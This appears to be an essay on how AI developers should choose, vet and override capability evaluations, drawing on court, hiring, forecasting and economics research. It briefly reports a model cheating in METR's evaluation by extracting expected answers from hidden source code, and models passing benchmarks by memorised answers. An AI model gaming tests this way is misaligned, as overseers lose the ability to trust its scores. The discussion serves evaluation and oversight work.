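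*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported their new role, but few showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (5%) or error rates (4%). They gave more weight to general acceptance than to the other criteria. Judges may also overestimate their preparation. According to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, 52% of state trial judges in a national survey thought their education had prepared them for the job.

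A judge might be unable to explain an error rate and still recognise a bad study. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested this more directly. Florida judges read about a sexual harassment case in which an expert wanted to present her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. Each judge read one of four versions of the study:

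1. a sound version;
2. a version with no control group, so there was nobody to compare the men with;
3. a version with a confound, meaning that something other than the material also differed between the groups;
4. a version open to experimenter bias, because a researcher who knew what to expect could have influenced the results.

The quality of the study made no reliable difference to judges' decisions. They would have admitted the sound version 17% of the time, the version without a control group 11%, the one with a confound 17% and the one open to experimenter bias 24%. The judges were skeptical of all four versions and excluded the sound one about as often as the flawed ones. Telling them a peer-reviewed journal had published the study made no difference either.

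Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher, and the study with a confound lower, than untrained judges did. But they were no better at marking down a study for a missing control group or possible experimenter bias. Kovera and McAuliff did not assign judges to receive training, so other differences between the groups could explain the results.

A later experiment, which Palo Alto University summarises, is closer to AI evaluation because it concerned the quality of a test. In 2019, Chorn and Kovera gave 111 judges and 95 attorneys a description of an expert's opinion on someone's intelligence. One group read about a highly reliable intelligence test whose administrator had no expectation about the result. A second group read about the same test with an administrator who expected a particular result, and a third read about an unreliable test. These differences did not affect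 the judges' ratings of scientific quality or their decisions to admit the evidence. The attorneys rated the unreliable test lower, but did not react to the administrator's expectations.

Members of the public seem to notice simpler flaws. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008) tested 248 people eligible for jury service. Participants rated an expert's evidence lower when the study behind it had no control group, but not when it had a confound or was open to experimenter bias. A manager might notice that a biology evaluation had no group working without the model, but could more easily miss that the novices with the model had an extra day to work, or that the staff scoring their answers knew who had used it.

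People who have no good way to assess a method may rely on its reputation. *What Do the Gatekeepers See?* reports interviews with 41 state judges, who were strongly influenced by the general reputation of each type of forensic evidence. Relying on reputation is sensible when a field has tested its methods thoroughly, but it can hide how often they fail. CSAFE, an American research centre on forensic statistics, surveyed 164 judges from 39 states and asked them to estimate the error rates of common forensic methods (CSAFE, 2025). Judges' estimates were too low on average, although those of lay people and lawyers were much worse, according to CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021). Judges with more training reported excluding a larger share of evidence. That would be an improvement only if they excluded the right evidence, and the experiments show that people can exclude a lot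 of evidence without being able to tell good from bad.

### Rejecting a sound method

Hiring gives examples of the opposite mistake. For *HR Professionals' Beliefs about Effective Human Resource Practices*, Rynes, Colbert and Brown (2002) sent a survey to 5,000 personnel professionals and got 959 responses. They asked how far people agreed with research findings, including findings on employee selection. They found that practitioners had far less faith in intelligence and personality tests as predictors of performance than the research supported. FORRT's entry on the study, in its online record of replications, lists a successful repeat from 2008, which again found large gaps between beliefs and research, especially on recruitment and selection.

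The respondents worked in personnel, so experience had not closed the gap. They were somewhat more likely to agree with the research if they held senior positions, had a professional certificate or read academic literature. Colbert, Rynes and Brown (2005), in *Who Believes Us?*, also found more agreement among managers who read academic journals. Reading may have changed these managers' minds, or those who already trusted research may have read more of it.

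Lawler argues in *Why HR practices are not evidence based* that practitioners may ignore even clear findings that conflict with what they prefer to do or believe is right. Managers at an AI developer might therefore still prefer an impressive demonstration to a well-designed test, even after being trained in evaluation.

However, hiring researchers could call these beliefs mistaken because they had compared test scores with how employees later performed. Nobody has comparable data on how scores in a biology evaluation relate to real attacks. A manager who distrusts an AI evaluation may be rejecting a sound method or may have noticed a real weakness. The hiring evidence shows that people with practical experience can be wrong about a test, but not which AI evaluations deserve more trust.

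### How far the vetting results apply to AI evaluation

The court studies may understate how well managers at AI developers choose methods. Many of these managers have technical backgrounds, and they see similar evaluations every few months. They can also question the staff who designed the evaluations, while judges in the experiments had to rely on a written summary. But questioning staff helps only if managers know what to ask. According to Palo Alto University, only a small percentage of judges in the 2019 experiment wrote questions that would have elicited information about the test's reliability and validity.

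In other respects, vetting an AI evaluation is harder. The flaws in the court studies appear in any textbook on research methods, whereas evaluators are still discovering how their tests can fail. A manager who had checked METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol for every textbook flaw might not have asked whether the model could extract the expected answer from hidden source code. Vetting an evaluation also means judging elicitation, which has no counterpart in the court studies. A model's low score may look convincing to someone who doesn't know that a better scaffold would raise it. Specialists can miss this too, as Anthropic's first-year review showed.

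A method's reputation is a poor substitute for specialist knowledge because it changes more slowly than the models do. METR's time horizons are among the best-known measures of AI capability, but an executive who trusted them for that reason might not have known that METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Non-specialists in older fields can at least rely on general acceptance, but there may not yet be a settled view of a new evaluation of AI research ability.

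### Overriding a result

The best evidence on overriding a test's recommendations comes from hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers saw the test's recommendations but could still hire a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who stayed for less time. If managers had made these exceptions because they knew something useful that the test had missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

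Some of these exceptions may have been good decisions, but on average, managers' judgement led to worse results than following the test would have. That test worked, so it doesn't follow that people should never override one that works poorly.

Human judgement can still improve a forecast if it is combined with the method's result instead of replacing it. In the experiment by Petropoulos and colleagues, averaging one participant's forecast with the algorithm's gave a lower scaled error than the algorithm alone in 90% of cases. Averaging also reduced the effect of poor judgement. Among people who ticked features, it cut the gap in scaled error between the best and worst performers by more than half. An AI developer could do the same with forecasts of when a model will reach some level of ability. It can't do so with a release decision, because "above the threshold" and "below the threshold"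 can't be averaged and the executive has to accept or reject the result.

People often have poor reasons for rejecting a method's result. Drawing on earlier research, Petropoulos and colleagues note that forecasters may override statistical results because they feel the forecasts belong to them, or because their employers judge them on whether they take action. Company politics can also influence the decision. Executives at an AI developer face another temptation, because overriding a result may let them release a product on time.

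A better reason to adjust a method's result is that the person knows something the method could not have taken into account. An executive who knows that engineers will finish a much better scaffold next month, for example, has good grounds to treat today's score as too low. A feeling that the model does not seem dangerous adds no such information. In his 1986 review, Armstrong similarly recommends letting experts adjust the estimate of the current situation, where they may know about events too recent to appear in the data, but not the forecast of how it will change.

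AI evaluations are less settled than job tests, so people will sometimes be right to override their results. METR, for example, did not rely on any of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and turned to other evidence instead. Because the model cheated, the result depended on the scoring rule, which was a reason to doubt both the reassuring figure of 11.3 hours and the alarming one of 270 hours. METR's decision would be more suspect if it had objected only to the figure it disliked.

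A hiring mistake costs a firm some money whether the manager overrates or underrates an applicant. If an AI developer wrongly treats a safe model as dangerous, it loses time and sales, and users lose a useful product. The opposite mistake may do far more harm, and to people outside the company. An executive therefore needs a stronger reason to override an alarming result than a reassuring one. OpenAI has followed something like this rule by treating models as above a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

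The hiring evidence is hardest to apply to AI evaluation where it depends on feedback. A firm can learn within months whether a new worker has stayed, and can compare managers who make many exceptions with managers who make few. If an AI developer releases a model despite an alarming score and nothing bad happens, the score may have been wrong, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to misuse the model yet. If the developer holds the model back, it learns even less about whether the danger was real. An executive with poor judgement could therefore override evaluations for years and still appear to have a perfect record.

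## How well specialists choose, and how to tell which to trust

Judges and personnel managers often fail to tell sound methods from flawed ones, which seems a good reason to let specialists choose. Specialists here are people trained in the subject of a test (such as virology), in measurement or in forecasting. They can interpret the records of a model's attempts and know the common mistakes in their field. But they also make large errors, particularly when a question about their subject requires a skill they haven't trained in.

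### Virologists and forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tested experts on questions that AI developers need to answer. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They asked when a language model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030, according to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. FRI and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 could already match a group of top virologists in April 2025.

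Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But the question was mainly about how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters also expected it to take until about 2030 to match the virologists. Part of the error may have come from misjudging how well the virologists would do, since FRI didn't measure their scores until after the survey.

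A developer that trusted these dates could have prepared dangerously late. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top virologists. The developer would have expected the higher risk to begin around 2030, but by the experts' own reasoning it had already begun.

A laboratory trial that summer was more reassuring. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, some without their biosecurity safeguards. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

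| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, even when forecasting results for the group without models, which required no knowledge of AI. They may have forgotten how hard routine laboratory work is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues also ranked the forecasters on 12 questions about the trial. Of the 15 most accurate, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. This is only suggestive, because there were few virologists and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

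The two FRI studies found errors in opposite directions. Experts expected models to take years longer to match virologists on a test than they actually took, but expected models to help novices in a laboratory much more than the models did. A developer therefore cannot correct expert forecasts by always assuming that AI is more dangerous, or always less dangerous, than the experts think.

The choice between a written test and a laboratory trial also changed the estimated risk. The test result implied a yearly risk of 1.5%, on the first group's reasoning. When the second group learned the trial's result, its median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial measured something closer to the real danger, but only about five people succeeded in one trial group and four in the other, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its result is also weak evidence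 about models released since.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether software developers, who use AI tools in their daily work, can judge whether those tools speed them up. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each developer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task.

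The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. They gave the experts details of the study and offered to pay them for accurate predictions.

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
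|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before starting | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

AI slowed the developers down, but afterwards they still believed it had sped them up. The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of a 2% to 39% increase in time.

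The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. But they got the direction of AI's effect on those times wrong. To see that effect, they would have needed to know how long the same task would have taken both with and without AI, which they never learn in ordinary work.

The trial also shows what measurement specialists add. Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a 34% slowdown, but the tasks on which developers could use AI were, by chance, slightly harder. Becker and colleagues used the developers' own forecasts to correct for difficulty, which reduced the estimate to 19%.

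Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings. The developers knew their projects unusually well, and the projects were old and averaged more than a million lines of code. AI might have helped more on a small new project, and later models might help more on any project.

### Surveys compared with experiments

The trial is strong evidence that AI developers should not rely on staff impressions to measure how much AI speeds up their research. But the method worked less well when METR (2026) repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with ten of the original participants and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning participants took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new participants took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

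METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Some developers also struggled to report their time because they worked on other things while an AI agent was running.

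In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) called this trial method unreliable, although it believed that recent models did speed developers up. It is now considering other designs, including shorter and better-paid experiments, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. Another option is to give everyone the same fixed tasks so that nobody can hold any back, but such tasks can be unrealistic. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which AI made developers 56% faster at building a very basic web server, a task that probably resembled much of the model's training data.

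Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, about how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR asked about the value of the work too, because people may use AI for quick tasks that matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard their project doesn't need. The median answers to its three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

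These answers are much higher than the experimental results. An 18% cut in time makes a person about 1.2 times as fast, and a 4% cut barely changes their speed. The survey took place later and covered different people, so misperception does not explain the whole gap. But METR found other signs of exaggeration. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

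In both studies, people chose whether to take part. The second trial lost developers who disliked working without AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. A survey is still much cheaper and easier to run inside a company than an experiment, and it can cover types of work that an experiment cannot. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who might give less biased answers than individual workers. This is plausible but untested, and the outside experts' estimates in the 2025 trial were less accurate than the developers' own.

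A company could learn more by running a small experiment with fixed tasks, asking the participants how much AI had helped, and using the gap between their answers and the measured effect to interpret a larger survey. METR knows of only one study that has collected both experimental and self-reported data on the same people and the same measure, its own 2025 trial.

### Tests that specialists approved and later rejected

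These studies mostly asked specialists to predict or estimate something. Specialists should be better at checking tests, but OpenAI's experience with coding benchmarks shows that they can approve a faulty one.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems. A model receives a problem description and the existing code, then writes a change that must pass hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024 to replace an earlier version in which some tests rejected correct solutions. Expert software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three to each, and OpenAI kept those that seemed sound.

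Many flawed problems remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

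That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Models could pass some flawed problems if they had seen the answers in training, and OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or solutions. A higher score might therefore have reflected better memory of the test instead of greater skill.

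The engineers who made the original selection had also been looking for these flaws. The later reviewers probably found more because OpenAI gave them problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, and assigned more people to each. A specialist's approval of a problem before any model has tried it is therefore weaker evidence than a review of actual attempts.

OpenAI recommended that developers instead report scores on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It had checked the new benchmark for signs that models had seen the answers and found fewer than in the old one. But it audited the tasks in a comparable way only later, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated process with a final human check classified 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) as broken. Software engineers reviewed each suspect task in groups of five and judged 249 (34.1% of the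 public tasks) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The errors in SWE-bench Pro could raise scores as well as lower them, because some hidden tests were so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% were broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, since only 70% of the tasks were sound. A manager therefore could not correct the score by adding a few points for unfair questions.

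OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both audits. They matter beyond coding because the company says its benchmark results inform decisions under the Preparedness Framework. Its specialists had just found two kinds of flaw in one benchmark, but they recommended a replacement before auditing the replacement for both.

Weaknesses in test design are common in published research too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. For example, an exam that bans calculators may use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on it and still struggle with the same mathematics when the numbers are larger.

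Specialists wrote these articles and other specialists accepted them for publication, but nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area. About 78% defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness" in tests of alignment. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

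The review covered conference papers, not the private evaluations that AI developers use, which may be better or worse. A benchmark may also be valid even if its article never explains why. Two expert reviewers assessed 46 of the articles and often disagreed about the same benchmark, even with a detailed form to fill in. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

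### Choosing between specialists who disagree

A manager who leaves the choice to specialists may therefore receive two conflicting recommendations. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman identified five sources of evidence a novice can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

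Suppose a company wants to know how much AI is speeding up its research. One specialist recommends surveying staff, and another recommends an experiment. The manager may be unable to assess either proposal but can still see how well each specialist answers the other. The one who prefers the experiment can point out that the developers METR studied felt faster with AI when they were slower. The one who prefers the survey can reply that many developers now refuse to work without AI, so an experiment would miss those who benefit most. If either has no answer, or keeps repeating the original claim, that counts against them. Goldman warned that a quick and fluent answer may only show skill in debating, so it is better to get the exchange in writing.

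The manager can also ask other specialists, but ten who agree may be little better than one if they all rely on the same source. In Goldman's account, extra opinions add evidence only if people reached them at least partly independently. The 88 outside experts in METR's trial came from two fields. The two groups predicted almost the same speedup on average, and both were wrong. They may all have relied on the same impressive benchmark results.

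Qualifications and the opinions of colleagues help in deciding which specialists to trust if they concern the right skill. A doctorate in virology is good evidence that someone can judge whether a question about cell culture is realistic, but much weaker evidence that they can predict how novices will perform or when a model will match their colleagues. It also matters whether a specialist has a stake in the choice, for example because they built one of the tests under discussion.

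Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, suggest that a manager without technical knowledge can also ask whether anyone independent has tested the method in a similar situation. They describe a published sales forecasting model whose inventors had tested it on only six observations from three products. When other researchers tested it on 55 observations from 14 products, they found no evidence that it beat a much simpler method. Three studies found that choosing methods with evidence behind them reduced forecasting errors by 18% on average.

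Armstrong and colleagues also offer a 28-point checklist, which they say lets non-experts spot dubious forecasts quickly. A checklist like this can help a manager ask better questions, but the number of broken rules does not show how wrong a forecast is. Armstrong and colleagues call the UN climate panel's forecasting methods invalid, partly because an audit by two of them found the panel had broken 72 of 89 forecasting principles. The auditors specialized in forecasting, not climate, so a manager would still need to ask climate scientists whether the principles suited physical models. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if a statistician rejected a virologist's test because it broke a general rule.

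### Scoring past forecasts

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who doesn't understand why an astronomer predicts an eclipse on a certain date can still see whether it happens. Similarly, a manager who knows no virology could have recorded the experts' forecasts for the Virology Capabilities Test and compared them with the result.

The Brier score is a standard way to make this comparison for events that either happen or do not. Each forecast is a probability p between 0 and 1. The outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average squared error over N forecasts:

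B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose two specialists, A and B, forecast the same four events.

| Event | Outcome | A's forecast | A's squared error | B's forecast | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
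| Average | | | **0.195** | | **0.205** |

A has the better score, but four events are far too few to show that A is the better forecaster. If the third event had happened, A would have scored 0.295, worse than B's unchanged 0.205. If the fourth had not happened, A would have scored 0.045, a very good score.

The gap between their squared errors has a standard deviation of about 0.27 across the four events. If later events were independent and varied as much, a manager would need nearly 2,900 events before an average gap of 0.01 reached twice its standard error, a common test of whether a difference is more than chance. An average gap of 0.05 would take about 115. Few specialists at an AI developer will have made that many scored forecasts, so a track record is more likely to reveal that someone is badly wrong than to show which of two good forecasters is better.

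The Brier score gives specialists a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has probability q but reports p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Small changes to the scoring rule can remove this incentive. In METR's trial, the payment to outside experts fell with their squared error but could not go below zero. Becker and colleagues chose this rule because it was simple, but acknowledged that an expert might sometimes earn more by reporting something other than their true belief.

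Track records are also of little use for judging forecasts of rare disasters. One person might put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. If no epidemic happens that year, their scores differ by only about 0.0002, although the second person thinks the danger is five times as great. The score also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. A developer should worry more about a specialist who repeatedly underestimates dangerous abilities, so it is worth checking the direction of the errors as well as the average.

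A developer can build a more useful record by asking specialists for forecasts about the evaluations themselves. Before a test, each specialist could give the probability that a better scaffold will raise the score by ten points, or that an audit will find more than a tenth of the tasks broken. These questions can be answered within weeks and concern the knowledge needed to choose a method. Everyone should answer the same questions, or a specialist could score well by choosing easy ones. For longer forecasts, FRI has announced a panel that will collect experts' predictions about AI progress over time.

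If the record doesn't show which of two specialists forecasts better, a manager can average their forecasts. In the example, the averages of 0.75, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.35 score 0.184, which is better than either specialist. Averaging won't always beat both specialists, but the averaged forecasts can never score worse than the average of the two specialists' scores. Across ten papers that Armstrong and colleagues reviewed, combining independent forecasts reduced error by 15% on average. If the specialists disagree about whether to use a survey or an experiment, the manager can run both if there is time. A large gap between the results is a reason to distrust both until someone can explain the gap.

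## When the people who know most also want a particular result

Track records and written debates can help a manager find the specialist who knows most, but they are less help if that specialist would gain from a particular answer. A team that has spent months building a test has a reason to defend it. Specialists may also favour methods that justify more research, or lean towards caution because a missed danger would hurt their reputation more than a false alarm. Those who own shares in the company may lean towards release.

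Managers have interests too. A product manager whose bonus depends on a launch date has a reason to prefer quick tests, light elicitation and thresholds that the model will stay under. People can favor the methods that suit them without being dishonest. For example, people who wanted a quick release of GPT-5.6 Sol and people who wanted a delay could each have argued in good faith for the rule for scoring its cheating runs that suited them.

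When a developer lets the people who know most choose its evaluation methods, it also gives their interests more influence. If someone else chooses, that person may not know enough to choose well. Economists have studied this trade-off in mathematical models. None of the models below was built for AI evaluation, but they show which facts should determine who chooses.

### Formal and real authority

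*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But a boss who knows much less than the subordinate, and wants roughly the same things, does better by approving whatever the subordinate proposes. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

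Suppose a manager and a specialist are looking for an evaluation method, and each may or may not find out how good the candidates are. The manager finds out with probability E and then picks the best method for the company, which is worth B. If only the specialist finds out, which the specialist does with probability e, they propose their own favourite and the manager accepts it. On average, the favourite is worth a fraction α of the best method. If neither finds out, the company adopts nothing. Before subtracting the cost of the manager's own effort, the company can expect

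EB + (1 − E)eαB

If E is 0.2, e is 0.7 and α is 0.6, this comes to 0.536B. The manager has all the formal authority but makes the real choice 20% of the time, while the specialist makes it 56% of the time.

If the manager hands over formal authority, the specialist's favourite wins whenever the specialist is informed, and the company can expect

eαB + (1 − e)EB

With the same numbers, this is only 0.48B, because the manager can no longer replace the specialist's favourite with something better. But specialists may work harder when nobody can overrule them. If the extra effort raises the specialist's chance of finding out from 70% to more than 84%, and the manager's chance stays the same, delegation becomes better. Aghion and Tirole describe this as a trade-off between initiative and loss of control.

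Real authority can also move to subordinates without anyone deciding that it should. In Aghion and Tirole's account, bosses who supervise too many activities lack the time to investigate each one, and they investigate less when a deadline is urgent. A subordinate might gain by submitting a proposal late if the boss would dislike it. Late proposals may therefore deserve extra scrutiny, such as a new scoring rule submitted the day before an AI developer makes a release decision.

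In the model, subordinates also choose what to tell the boss. If a subordinate's interests differ greatly from the boss's, the subordinate may withhold information that would help the boss investigate and overrule them. For example, an evaluation team might leave the weaknesses of its preferred test out of a report. If their interests are close enough, the boss's authority can instead encourage the subordinate to share information.

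The distinction fits OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives rely on reports from the people who chose the tests. The model's assumptions fit less well. In the model, an uninformed boss can safely approve a proposal because the subordinate's favourite is never worse than doing nothing. But a test that passes dangerous AI models can be worse than no test if it persuades executives to release one they would otherwise have held back. People in the model also know whether they are informed, whereas the studies of judges suggest that non-specialists may not.

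Aghion and Tirole ask which arrangement is best for the boss. At an AI developer, the boss may be the person who most wants the release, while many of the people at risk are outside the company. Keeping authority with the boss limits the effect of a specialist's bias, but not the effect of the boss's own.

### Delegating the decision or asking for advice

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that a manager who doubts a specialist's motives does better to delegate a decision than to ask for advice and keep the decision, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the manager's uncertainty. Keeping a right of veto usually makes things worse too, except when the conflict is extreme.

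Suppose a manager must decide how many weeks a team should spend on elicitation. The right number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and only a specialist knows it. The specialist always wants one week more than the right number, which is a bias of 0.1 on a scale where ten weeks equals 1. The loss is the square of the difference between the manager's choice and the right number, so large errors matter much more than small ones.

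If the manager delegates, the team always spends one week too many, and the loss is 0.1², or 0.010. If the manager decides without information, the best choice is five weeks, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Advice falls between the two. If the manager believed whatever number the specialist gave, the specialist would add a week. The manager would learn to subtract a week, so the specialist would add more, and the numbers would soon be useless. The manager can believe only vague advice, which here means at most whether the right number is below or above three weeks. The manager then picks the middle of that range, which is 1.5 or 6.5 weeks. A specialist who knows that the right number is exactly three wants four, which is 2.5 weeks from either choice, so they gain nothing by lying. The average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

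The table repeats the calculation for other levels of bias.

| Specialist's bias | Loss from delegating | Loss from asking for advice | Loss from deciding uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (half a week) | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 (one week) | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 (two weeks) | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 (three weeks) | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Delegation stops being worthwhile when the bias reaches about 0.29, where its square is 1/12. Advice becomes useless at a slightly smaller bias, 0.25, because the specialist would then always give the answer that led to more weeks.

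These figures assume that the specialist knows the right answer exactly and that the manager knows the size and direction of the specialist's bias. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) cites an earlier result that advice can do better than delegation when the manager is unsure of the bias. The figures also use squared error, which treats too much elicitation and too little as equally bad. At an AI developer, too little could mean missing a dangerous ability, so delegating to a specialist who wants too much is safer than the figures indicate, and delegating to a manager who wants too little is more dangerous.

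The advantage of delegation also depends on having many options, as when choosing a number of weeks. Garfagnini and colleagues studied decisions with only two options, accept or reject, where the adviser leans towards accepting. If the bias is small, advice and delegation lead to the same decisions, because the boss does best to follow every recommendation. If the bias is large enough, a boss who would otherwise reject should ignore the advice and keep the decision. If the boss has useful information of their own, advice is better than delegation. Approving a test or releasing a model is usually a choice between two options, so the case for delegating it is weaker than the case for delegating how much elicitation to do.

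In that model, requiring both people to agree is worse than asking for advice. The adviser knows a proposal will go ahead only if the boss independently approves it too, and so can be less careful. An evaluation team might similarly vote for a weak test because it expects an executive to catch any problems.

Whether specialists decide or only advise may also affect what they try to learn. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, a paper in the *American Economic Review*, models an expert who chooses what to investigate. An expert with the power to decide learns which action is best for them and takes it. If the expert only advises, the boss will discount advice based on that kind of information, so the expert can have a reason to learn things that are equally useful to both.

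Checkable evidence changes the comparison most. Suppose the specialist has records that prove how many weeks the model needs, and the manager knows they exist. If the specialist shows only some of them, or none, the manager can assume the lowest number consistent with what was shown. The specialist always wants more weeks, so they do best to show everything. The loss then falls to zero, below the 0.010 from delegating. This works only if the manager can understand the records and nobody has influenced what they contain. The second condition fails when a specialist who wants a particular result designs the test, because they then decide what evidence there will be.

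### When an interested party designs the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone can gain from designing a test even if they must report the result honestly and everyone knows their motives. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The investigation that produces the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, and the judge convicts 60% of the time.

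The same reasoning applies to a developer's board deciding whether to release a model. Suppose 30% of models like the one under review are dangerous, and the board will release one only if the chance that it is dangerous is at most 10%. Without a test, the board would release nothing. A perfect test would pass the 70% of models that are safe.

A designer who wants as many releases as possible would pass every safe model, and as many dangerous ones as the board will tolerate. If m is the miss rate, the share of dangerous models that the test passes as safe, the chance that a passing model is dangerous is

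0.3m / (0.7 + 0.3m)

This equals 0.1 when m is about 0.26. Of 1,000 models, all 700 safe ones would pass, along with about 78 of the 300 dangerous ones. The board would release 78% of models instead of 70%.

The designer does not have to deceive the board, because releasing a model that passes is consistent with the board's own rule even if its members know the miss rate and the designer's motives. But the board does no better with this test than it would by releasing nothing. A board that accepts up to a 10% chance of danger treats one dangerous release as nine times as bad as one safe release is good, so the 78 dangerous releases cancel out the benefit of the 700 safe ones. With a perfect test, the board would have kept that whole benefit.

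A stricter board leaves the designer less room, as the table shows for the same 30% starting chance.

| Highest chance of danger the board accepts | Designer's best miss rate | Models released |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 26% | 78% |
| 5% | 12% | 74% |
| 1% | 2% | 71% |

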